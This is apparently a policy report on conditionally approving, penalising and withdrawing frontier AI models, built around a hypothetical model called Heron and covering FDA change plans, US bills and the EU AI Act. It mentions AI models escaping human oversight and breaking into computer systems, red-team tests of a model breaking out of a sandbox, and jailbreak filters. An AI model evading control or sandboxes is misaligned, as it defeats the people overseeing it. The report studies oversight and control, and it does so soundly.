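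People could also tamper with the chips. *Near-Term Enforcement* argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is less reassuring about the use of stolen models than about training, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A thief could also look for older chips without the lock.

The regulator would have to choose how long each licence lasts. With a 30-day licence, a model could run for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it. A one-day licence would stop it sooner, but a fault at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals' AI systems within a day. Whoever held the signing key would also have great power over the economy.

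For a hosted model like Heron, chip licences would help most if Northfield refused an order to shut it down. Logs and unannounced tests are better for catching ordinary breaches, and a regulator could start using them now.

### When does an update need fresh permission?

The FDA faces this problem with medical devices that use AI. Its solution is to approve a range of future changes along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan should have three parts:

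- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version keeps this structure. A manufacturer that follows its plan can make the listed changes without applying again. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends listing only a few, each specific enough to test. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

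The guidance includes a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the AI to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. After retraining, the false alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged, but the AI can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs new permission to offer this ability because the plan didn't include a way to test it. A regulator that checked only the false alarm rate and sensitivity would have missed the change.

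The manufacturer must also follow the plan's method for evaluating a change. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a planned improvement but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its plan, so it must apply again.

Suppose Northfield wants Heron to run code, so that it can check whether its repairs work. A change plan for this tool might say:

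1. **Change.** Heron may run code for up to ten minutes in a sealed copy of the customer's software, with no internet connection.
2. **Test.** Hired attackers make 3,000 attempts to get Heron out of the sealed copy, and none succeeds. Heron's scores on tests of attack skill stay within the range that Northfield predicted.
3. **Risks.** Running code may help Heron turn a flaw into a working attack. Northfield can switch the tool off within an hour.

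If the regulator approved this plan, Northfield could add the tool once it passed the tests. Northfield would need new permission to connect the tool to the internet, because Heron could then reach other people's systems.

Fine-tuning is harder to approve in advance because a customer could train Heron on examples that weaken its safeguards, and Northfield can't test versions that don't exist yet. The first fine-tuning feature should need a separate decision. After that, a plan could allow customers to adapt Heron to their own programming languages if the weights stay on Northfield's servers and each new version passes the attack tests before anyone uses it.

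A plan also has to prevent small changes from adding up. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares each new version of the monitor with the original device. Suppose Northfield's plan allows the share of misuse that Heron's safeguards catch to fall by up to two percentage points, and each of its ten updates lowers it by one point. If Northfield compared each version only with the previous one, all ten updates would pass, and the share caught would fall by ten points. The third update would fail if each version were compared with the original.

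This method suits a general-purpose model less well than a hospital monitor, because the model has no narrow intended use and may gain abilities that nobody thought to test. The regulator could partly solve this by requiring a fixed set of danger tests for every version and new approval whenever a score falls outside the predicted range. A proposed California ballot measure takes a simpler approach, requiring companies to notify a new commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities (California Attorney General, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies*, 2026). Companies might then have to file a notice for almost every release, including many that make only harmless improvements.

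### Which penalties discourage delay?

Suppose Heron earns Northfield $20 million a month after running costs, and the required study has a 40% chance of failing. Assume for simplicity that a failure would end all of this income. If Northfield delivers the study on time, it can expect 60% of $20 million, or $12 million a month. If it delays without penalty, it keeps the full $20 million, so each month of delay is worth $8 million.

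A single fine of $1 million would cancel the gain from less than four days of delay. A daily fine would have to be about $267,000 to cancel the whole gain, or about $667,000 if Northfield were certain that Heron would fail. The developers with the worst models gain most from delay, and the regulator can't easily tell which ones they are.

The table compares Northfield with a developer that earns the same income but has a 90% chance of failing. It shows what each gains or loses from being six months late:

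| Penalty | 40% chance of failing | 90% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order with no fine | +$48 million | +$108 million |
| Single fine of $1 million | +$47 million | +$107 million |
| Fine of $300,000 a day | −$6 million | +$54 million |
| Access and income cut by half | −$12 million | +$48 million |
| Loss of a $50 million bond | −$2 million | +$58 million |
| Six-month wait for a new model worth $25 million a month | −$102 million | −$42 million |
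| Permission expires when the study is due | −$72 million | −$12 million |

A **correction order** tells the developer to fix a problem by a certain date. It suits honest mistakes, such as a customer list with one wrong entry, but it gives a stalling developer more time.

**Tighter limits** reduce both the developer's income and the public's exposure. They discourage delay only if the share of income the developer keeps is smaller than its chance of passing the study. For example, halving access discourages delay by a developer with a 60% chance of passing, but not by one with a 10% chance.

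**Daily fines** would work better as a percentage of the model's revenue, because a fixed sum that hurts a start-up may be trivial for a large company. A **bond** is money that the developer deposits before release and loses if it breaks the terms. It protects the regulator if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to pay, but small firms may be unable to raise the deposit. Once the developer has lost the whole bond, the bond also gives it no further reason to comply quickly.

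**Refusing to approve the next model** is a strong threat to a company that releases one every few months. But it doesn't deter a company that plans to leave the business, and it makes customers wait for a model that may be safer than the old one.

**Automatic expiry** is the only one of these penalties that removes all the model's income without requiring the regulator to act. European and Japanese drug regulators already use end dates. But an end date that falls after the study is due can make delay profitable. Heron's permission lasts for three months after its study is due, and delaying for all three would be worth $24 million to Northfield if it faced no penalty in the meantime. The regulator should tighten the limits from the first day the study is late and let the permission expire if the study still hasn't arrived by the end date.

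Expiry also hurts customers. Hospitals that rely on Heron would lose it and would probably ask the regulator for an extension. The regulator could make refusing easier by requiring customers to keep an alternative ready. It should also promise in advance that it won't extend a permission because a study is late.

Fines need to be larger for hidden breaches than for late studies, which everyone can see. If Northfield could earn $3 million by selling access to unlisted customers and had a 25% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $12 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

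### Staff, access and speed

The audit of Heron would flag about 350 requests a week for people to read. If each took 15 minutes, that would be enough work for two or three people. A regulator overseeing 20 such models would need about 50 reviewers, plus engineers, investigators and lawyers.

The *FRONTIER Act*, the July 2026 House bill, does not provide for such an office. It assigns most of its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post created in a single line of the bill's definitions. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write rules for developers' safety frameworks, set up a licensing system for outside verifiers and create confidential channels for incident reports. The bill authorises no budget for the office and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft gave similar duties to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, with $100 million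 a year for three years and permission to pay technical staff above the normal government scale.

An office that starts with no staff would probably miss the 180-day deadline or copy its rules from the companies it regulates. Congress could still add funding and hiring powers, because the bill is at an early stage. Licence fees could cover some of the cost, but the bill lets the office charge very few of them.

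Officials need both expertise and the independence to reach their own conclusions. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The European Union partly addressed this problem in June 2026 by setting up a panel of 60 independent experts who can issue an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model. The Next Web reports that an alert triggers the European Commission's powers to investigate, and that a third of the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

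The regulator also needs permanent access to the developer's records, since it could lose weeks negotiating over each request. In September, California's governor asked state agencies to consider embedded auditors, who would work inside AI companies. These auditors could notice problems quickly but might become too friendly with the people they inspect. Rotating them every year or so would reduce that risk.

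Governments are slow compared with the technology. California has until January 2028 to certify its first independent verifiers under SB 813, although the governor has told agencies to speed up. A model released in December 2026 and used for 10 to 15 months could be retired before that deadline.

### Do uncheckable conditions only reassure?

A sceptic might say that a condition nobody can check is worse than no condition. Northfield's customers promise to use Heron only on software they own or maintain, but the regulator can't see what they do with the answers. The promise may still persuade the public that Heron is under control, and lead officials to approve a model they would otherwise have refused.

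An end date partly answers this objection because it shifts the burden of proof. Northfield has to show that its customers kept to the rules or lose its permission, whereas without an end date the regulator has to discover a breach and prove it. This gives Northfield a reason to keep better records, which it is much better placed to do than the regulator.

But this works only if the regulator is willing to let the permission expire. Northfield also still controls much of the evidence, and it could present good records from careful customers while knowing nothing about the careless ones. An end date also doesn't prevent harm while the permission is in force.

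The regulator should therefore replace a vague condition with one it can check. For instance, Heron could refuse to scan any code until the customer proves control of it by adding a short file that Northfield supplies. A dishonest customer could still copy someone else's code into its own account and add the file there, but auditors could look for such copies. If the regulator can't find a workable check, it should ignore the condition when deciding whether to approve Heron.

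## What legal powers exist or are proposed to suspend or revoke permission?

The European Commission can order a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. No current US federal law was written to let the government suspend a model, but several bills in Congress would create that power. The bills differ most on whether the government must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe.

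### Taking back a licence under existing US law

If Congress created a licence for frontier models, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, would already limit how a regulator could suspend or revoke it. The Act defines a licence broadly enough to include a conditional approval. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, an agency must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify this and give the holder a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

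If Northfield gave Heron to an unlisted hospital by mistake, the regulator would have to write to the company and let it correct the error. If Northfield sold access to unlisted customers on purpose, or if criminals were using Heron to break into hospitals, the regulator could start proceedings without a warning. How the rules would treat a late study is less clear. Northfield could argue that delivering it two months late achieves compliance, which would weaken the deadline.

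The same provision causes a bigger problem for permissions that expire. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. Northfield could apply in month 11 and keep selling Heron long after month 12 if the regulator was slow to decide, as the owners of early nuclear plants kept their provisional licences for years.

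Congress could prevent this by stating in the AI law that the permission ends on its end date regardless. It would have to do so expressly, because the Act doesn't allow later laws to override it by implication. The regulator might also be able to prevent it without Congress, because the protection covers only an application that is "timely and sufficient" under the regulator's own rules, and those rules could treat an application without the finished study as insufficient.

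Congress has exempted export controls from these requirements, so they gave Anthropic no protection in June 2026.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can ask the developer to:

- comply with its duties under the Act, such as providing technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
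- restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The demanding test of serious and substantiated concern applies only to the second kind of measure. Under the article, a restriction or withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", although EU law also requires it to be proportionate.

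Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The model then stays on the market under promises the Commission can enforce, which is close to conditional approval granted after release. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June were much less formal.

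The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. A challenge doesn't suspend a decision automatically, but a court can suspend it while the case continues, as happened with the drug Ocaliva.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have publicly ordered any restriction or withdrawal under Article 93 in the powers' first four months.

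### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute found mainly require disclosure and reporting. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that fully disclosed a dangerous model could comply with most of its duties and keep selling the model.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

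The most detailed US proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that had not needed approval. A developer would have to publish a report on a new frontier model's abilities and risks before or when deploying it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office. Nobody would have to accept the report, so an emergency order might be the government's first decision about the model.

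The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that public sources do not
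- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This definition is loose, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but it would be better for Congress to settle the question. The FDA's rules on dangerous products offer a clearer test, which is whether the danger is too serious to continue while a formal hearing takes place.

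In other ways the power is narrow. Neither a million separate frauds nor a gradual decline in what pupils learn would count as a single incident. The Secretary could not use section 8 against a developer merely because a study was late. The Secretary could therefore use it to enforce very little of Northfield's licence.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the model must undergo a technical assessment that uses them. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot veto the order.

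An order can cover only certain people, uses or means of access, and it can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could let 400 hospitals and banks keep using Heron while suspending it for everyone else until Northfield installed a better filter. In practice this would be a conditional permission, although the government would have to renew it to keep it in force. An order can also cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

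Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any model made by changing the original's weights, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. By default, it also covers new models trained substantially on the original's answers, but only those developed after the order arrives. If Northfield had already trained a smaller model on Heron's answers, the order would cover that model only if the Secretary named it too. An order binds Northfield, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would not bind most strangers who already had a copy of the weights.

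### One order from start to finish

Suppose Northfield has released Heron to the public under this bill, with no licence. Outside researchers then show the Secretary that Heron can take over the controls of a water plant without human help.

| Day | What happens | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order that restricts Heron to listed organisations | A preliminary determination is enough |
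| 3 | Congressional committees have a copy | Within 3 days |
| 4 | Northfield applies for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| 34 | The Secretary hears the case and upholds the order | Within 30 days of the application |
| 40 | A final order replaces the provisional one | Before the provisional order lapses on day 41 |
| 42 | Northfield sues, and the court has 10 days to set a schedule | After the final order |
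| 60 | Northfield passes the tests named in the order and applies to have it lifted | At any time |
| 74 | The Secretary lifts the order | Within 14 days of the application |

Normally, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before day 0. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer that chance promptly afterwards.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing, the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that is sooner, so asking early can shorten it. If the Secretary had not decided Northfield's case by day 45, the order would lapse and the bill would not allow a final order. The Secretary also could not serve a second provisional order on the same facts. Delay would therefore hurt the government, whereas drug companies often profited from slow proceedings.

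A final order lasts 90 days, so in the example it would lapse on day 130. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Without renewal, a model could be restricted for 135 days, or roughly 30% to 45% of a life of 10 to 15 months.

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets those criteria or the imminent risk has passed. A sensible order for Heron might require that hired attackers fail to take over a simulated water plant in 3,000 attempts.

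### Courts and penalties under the bill

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting, where agencies use the same standard to suspend suppliers, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is considerably easier to meet than the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. The Secretary can also choose the officer who runs the hearing, so the government would largely be judging its own case.

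No court could review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days with no final order, a judge might never review it, even though it would have been in force for 10% to 15% of the model's life. The Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders, so customers might learn about one only from the developer.

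A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is unlawful, or if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the Secretary didn't consider the evidence or didn't give a reasonable explanation. A judge who would have decided differently might still have to uphold the order.

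Anyone bound by an order who violates it could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. That is 15 times the average daily revenue of Heron, which earns $20 million a month. It would be much less of a deterrent to a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in about $55 million a day. The criminal penalties would matter more to such a company, because anyone who wilfully violates an order could face up to ten years in prison.

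The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This would be a valuable protection, but officials might get around it by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act a "visibility bill" with "a big stick attached". The two parts are connected because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their records, and it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary if it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Verifiers would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, much as drug regulators do for medicines, but a model that failed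 this test could stay on sale if the danger was not imminent.

### The November revision and its rivals

The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted one national standard, and Representative Obernolte's office quoted a supporter who preferred that to 50 different state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had helped write the bill, released a summary of her own updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. It would still let the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, has not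 formally joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to approval regulation. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, with independent verification organisations helping to supply the evidence. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would also shift the burden of proof to developers, since whoever needs permission normally has to make the case for it.

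The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The federal testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable, or require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

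The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Until the standards were in place, the Secretary could halt models but would have little of the evidence needed to use that power well.

Senator Mark Warner's July bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. That minimum would be about 15% of Heron's income, so Northfield might pay it and keep the model available. The text from Warner's office (2026) defines frontier models by how well they perform, or could be modified to perform, at tasks that pose serious risks. This avoids a computing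 threshold, which better training methods could make obsolete.

Warner has also proposed a bill that would give officials 45 days of early access to a model, 15 days longer than the voluntary period in Executive Order 14409. Officials could use that time to test the model and warn of any dangers, but they would need a separate power to stop its release.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further than Warner by making testing by the Department of Energy compulsory. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the minimum fine at $1 million a day, enough to take all of Heron's income.

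A bipartisan group of senators, including Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, has been trying to agree on a broader bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has offered a separate framework.

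### What the companies propose

Anthropic's July 2025 framework would have required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and test summaries. It did not propose that anyone approve a model before release.

A later draft bill from Anthropic did include a power to block models, but the government could use it only by showing a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, unlike the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

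OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes tests for severe risks, transparency reports that people can compare, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably means federal agencies would buy only models that met the requirements. Losing government customers could be expensive, but it would not keep a model from the public.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for relying on test methods that don't exist yet. The institute argues that the blueprint presents duties as a list, although some have to wait for others. For example, auditors can't check a severe-risk test until somebody has developed a good one.

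### Who has to prove what?

| Proposal | Who acts | Main evidence | Who must make the case | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding, sometimes with a technical assessment | The government | The Secretary can halt or restrict a model at any time |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Work by independent verifiers | The developer | No release without approval |
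| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce and CAISI | Tests by government evaluators | The developer must meet federal standards | The Secretary can block release |
| Warner's July bill | National Security Agency | The weights and technical details | The developer only has to give access | Release waits at least 21 days |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | Government tests | The developer must submit the model | Release waits for testing |
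| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court | Whatever the government presents | The government | A court can block the model |

The institute's criticism matters for all these proposals because, without a reliable test for a danger, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer might fail to get a safe model approved because it couldn't prove that the model was safe. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the government might fail to stop a dangerous model because it couldn't prove the danger.

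A conditional approval can divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer has to justify keeping or widening its permission. But it is fairer to ask the government for some evidence if it wants an emergency halt during the permitted period, because it has already accepted the developer's first case.

Which fact the government has to prove also matters. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model will help someone kill 50 people. They can't show that the deaths are more likely than not, but they may be able to show that a serious risk exists. A law should require proof of the risk, as the FRONTIER Act does, rather than proof that the disaster will happen.

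### Fast orders or a court first?

US law already contains both approaches. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood, but gave patients up to 90 days to change treatment. By contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must ask a federal court to act against an imminently hazardous product.

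The case for fast orders without a court is strongest when harm could spread within hours, such as when an AI agent has escaped its developer's control. Officials may also have classified evidence that they can't quickly show to a court. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) cites the summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems, as a reason for binding federal rules. The letter argues that the government, not the companies, should set the safety standards, but it does not specifically ask for orders without a court.

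Waiting for a court to decide before suspending a model is worthwhile if the model's daily benefits exceed the expected daily harm. Suppose a model brings society $5 million of benefits a day and has a 10% chance of having a flaw that could cause a $1 billion disaster. If a flawed model has a 1% chance of causing the disaster on any given day, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $1 million a day, so it is better to leave the model running while the court decides. If the daily chance is 10%, the expected harm is $10 million a day, and the government should stop the model first.

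The argument for requiring a court's approval before a suspension rests on the risk of abuse. A Secretary who can halt a product for 45 days without a judge's approval can badly damage a company that has annoyed the president, even if every order eventually lapses. A rival that launches a similar model during those weeks may keep the customers it gains. Anthropic has an interest in making its own models harder to block, but it also has recent experience of a broad order with no written explanation.

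Court approval can be quick, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day and, in urgent cases, without hearing the other side first. But judges know little about AI and may accept whatever officials tell them about national security, so a rushed hearing might provide less protection than it appears to.

A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary act alone for about seven days, then require a judge's approval to continue. The government could still stop a fast-moving danger, and an official with a weak case, who might otherwise never have to defend it, would have to do so within about a week. The Secretary could have longer to act alone if the restriction were narrower and left most users with access, because a mistake would do less damage.

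### Where the proposals stand

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

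The Senate moved no faster. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a joint bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold reported disagreements over how far the bill should go, but still called it the most likely route to a law in 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Warner tried to get an AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican objected. On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner would keep trying.

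Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three newest proposals with a Republican backer, is still a discussion draft. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help Trahan and Schiff, but their bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Until a bill passes, a Secretary of Commerce who wants to stop a model will have to rely on persuasion or on laws written for other purposes, such as export controls.

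## Can a released model be withdrawn in practice?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, though it can't take back answers that users have saved. If customers run the model on their own machines, withdrawal depends on their cooperation. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can withdraw it. Even a hosted model gets harder to withdraw as people come to rely on it.

### Who can switch it off?

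| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Minutes to hours | Saved answers, and models trained on them |
| Several companies' clouds | The developer, with each cloud company's help | Hours | The same, plus any copies of the weights that the cloud companies haven't deleted |
| A customer's own machines | The customer | Minutes to months | A working model, if the customer keeps it |
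| Anywhere, from published weights | Nobody | Never completely | Every downloaded copy and modified version |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on other companies' clouds as well as Anthropic's own services, so Anthropic needed those companies' help to shut the models down in June 2026. About four hours after the government's order, Amazon posted a notice telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, as reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Sessions already running began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). When the government lifted the order, Anthropic restored Fable first on its own services and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

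Anthropic says it cannot disable the copies of Claude that the Pentagon runs on classified networks. One of its executives wrote in a March court filing that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology" (quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). Its lawyers told an appeals court in April that there was no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the government was arguing that the company's influence over its models made it a security risk. But if the claim is right, only the Pentagon could carry out an order to withdraw these copies.

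As with chip licences, a regulator could require installed copies of a model to stop working unless they receive a new digital key every week. But a determined customer might get around this requirement, and a classified network may not accept regular messages from outside.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Websites can still delete their own copies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks. But in July it hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, and many were still there in November.

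Takedowns make a model harder to find. They also limit the use of very large models more than smaller ones, because few people own enough chips to run one of that size. Everyone else has to rent access from a hosting company, and a regulator can order that company to stop offering the model.

The last good chance to withdraw an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That left 12 days to discover a serious problem. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It first gave the model to selected security partners in controlled environments and delayed publishing the weights while it finished its safety work (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*).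 A regulator could turn this kind of delay into a hold point.

### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same working model as someone who downloads published weights, but the developer may not know about the theft. If only one group has the stolen copy, the police could in principle find and destroy it, although they could never be sure it was the only copy.

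If a model is stolen, shutting down the hosted service would take it away from honest users but leave the thief's copy running. Unless the service is dangerous too, the developer should usually keep it open to defenders, who need the model to find and repair flaws the thief could exploit.

A leak at one company could also force another to withdraw its model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which one company's best model leaks, and outsiders use it to find ways past a second company's filters faster than that company can block them. The second company then has to shut down its model, which is more capable than the leaked one.

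Withdrawing a model stops people from collecting more of its answers, but they can still train other models on the answers they have. If Northfield withdrew Heron after 30 days at two million requests a day, its customers could have saved up to 60 million answers. An emergency order might cover a model trained on those answers, but officials would have to find it first, and a model's weights contain no list of its training texts.

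### Smaller corrections

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper in 2023 as advice to AI companies, long before the Fable shutdown. They considered only hosted models, since they thought their measures largely unenforceable for open ones. They proposed limits on users, frequency of use, features and purposes, with a full shutdown as the last resort. Developers have since used most of these measures:

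| Correction | Example from 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block users, or keep only approved ones | Mythos 5 returned for a list of US organisations | Attackers may take over an approved account |
| Limit features | Fable 5 returned with a filter against a known trick | The filter also blocks harmless work |
| Return to an earlier version | Fable's blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 | The older model may have the same problem |
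| Remove the model | Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone | Defenders lose it too |

The third correction, moving users to an older model, helps only if the older model lacks the dangerous ability. Officials were alarmed that Fable could identify certain software flaws, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify them too, so the move did not remove that ability. It did remove access to Fable's stronger hacking skills, which someone might have unlocked with a better trick.

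A developer can shut down a model by taking it off the market, cutting the power to its servers, promising not to bring it back without an independent review, or destroying the weights. Destroying the weights is the hardest to reverse and would prevent investigators from studying what went wrong, so a regulator should normally require the developer to store them securely instead.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted some corrections to be automatic because a person might respond too slowly. Anthropic's 2026 plan for the most severe jailbreaks relies partly on people. The company promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed how serious a jailbreak was, and to have a team watching for reports around the clock.

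### What happens when people depend on a model?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model for most ChatGPT users, from its consumer apps. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in an online question session with OpenAI's staff. On 11 August, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the company had brought the model back for paying users, some of whom had been cancelling their subscriptions. Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed it again.

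Some users become emotionally attached to models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that fans had recently held for an older model, Claude 3, and ended with an attempt to resurrect it.

GPT-4o should have been easy to withdraw because OpenAI had a newer replacement ready. A regulator removing a model for safety reasons would have a stronger motive to resist complaints than OpenAI did. But the regulator might also face more anger, especially if users couldn't see the danger and had nothing comparable to switch to.

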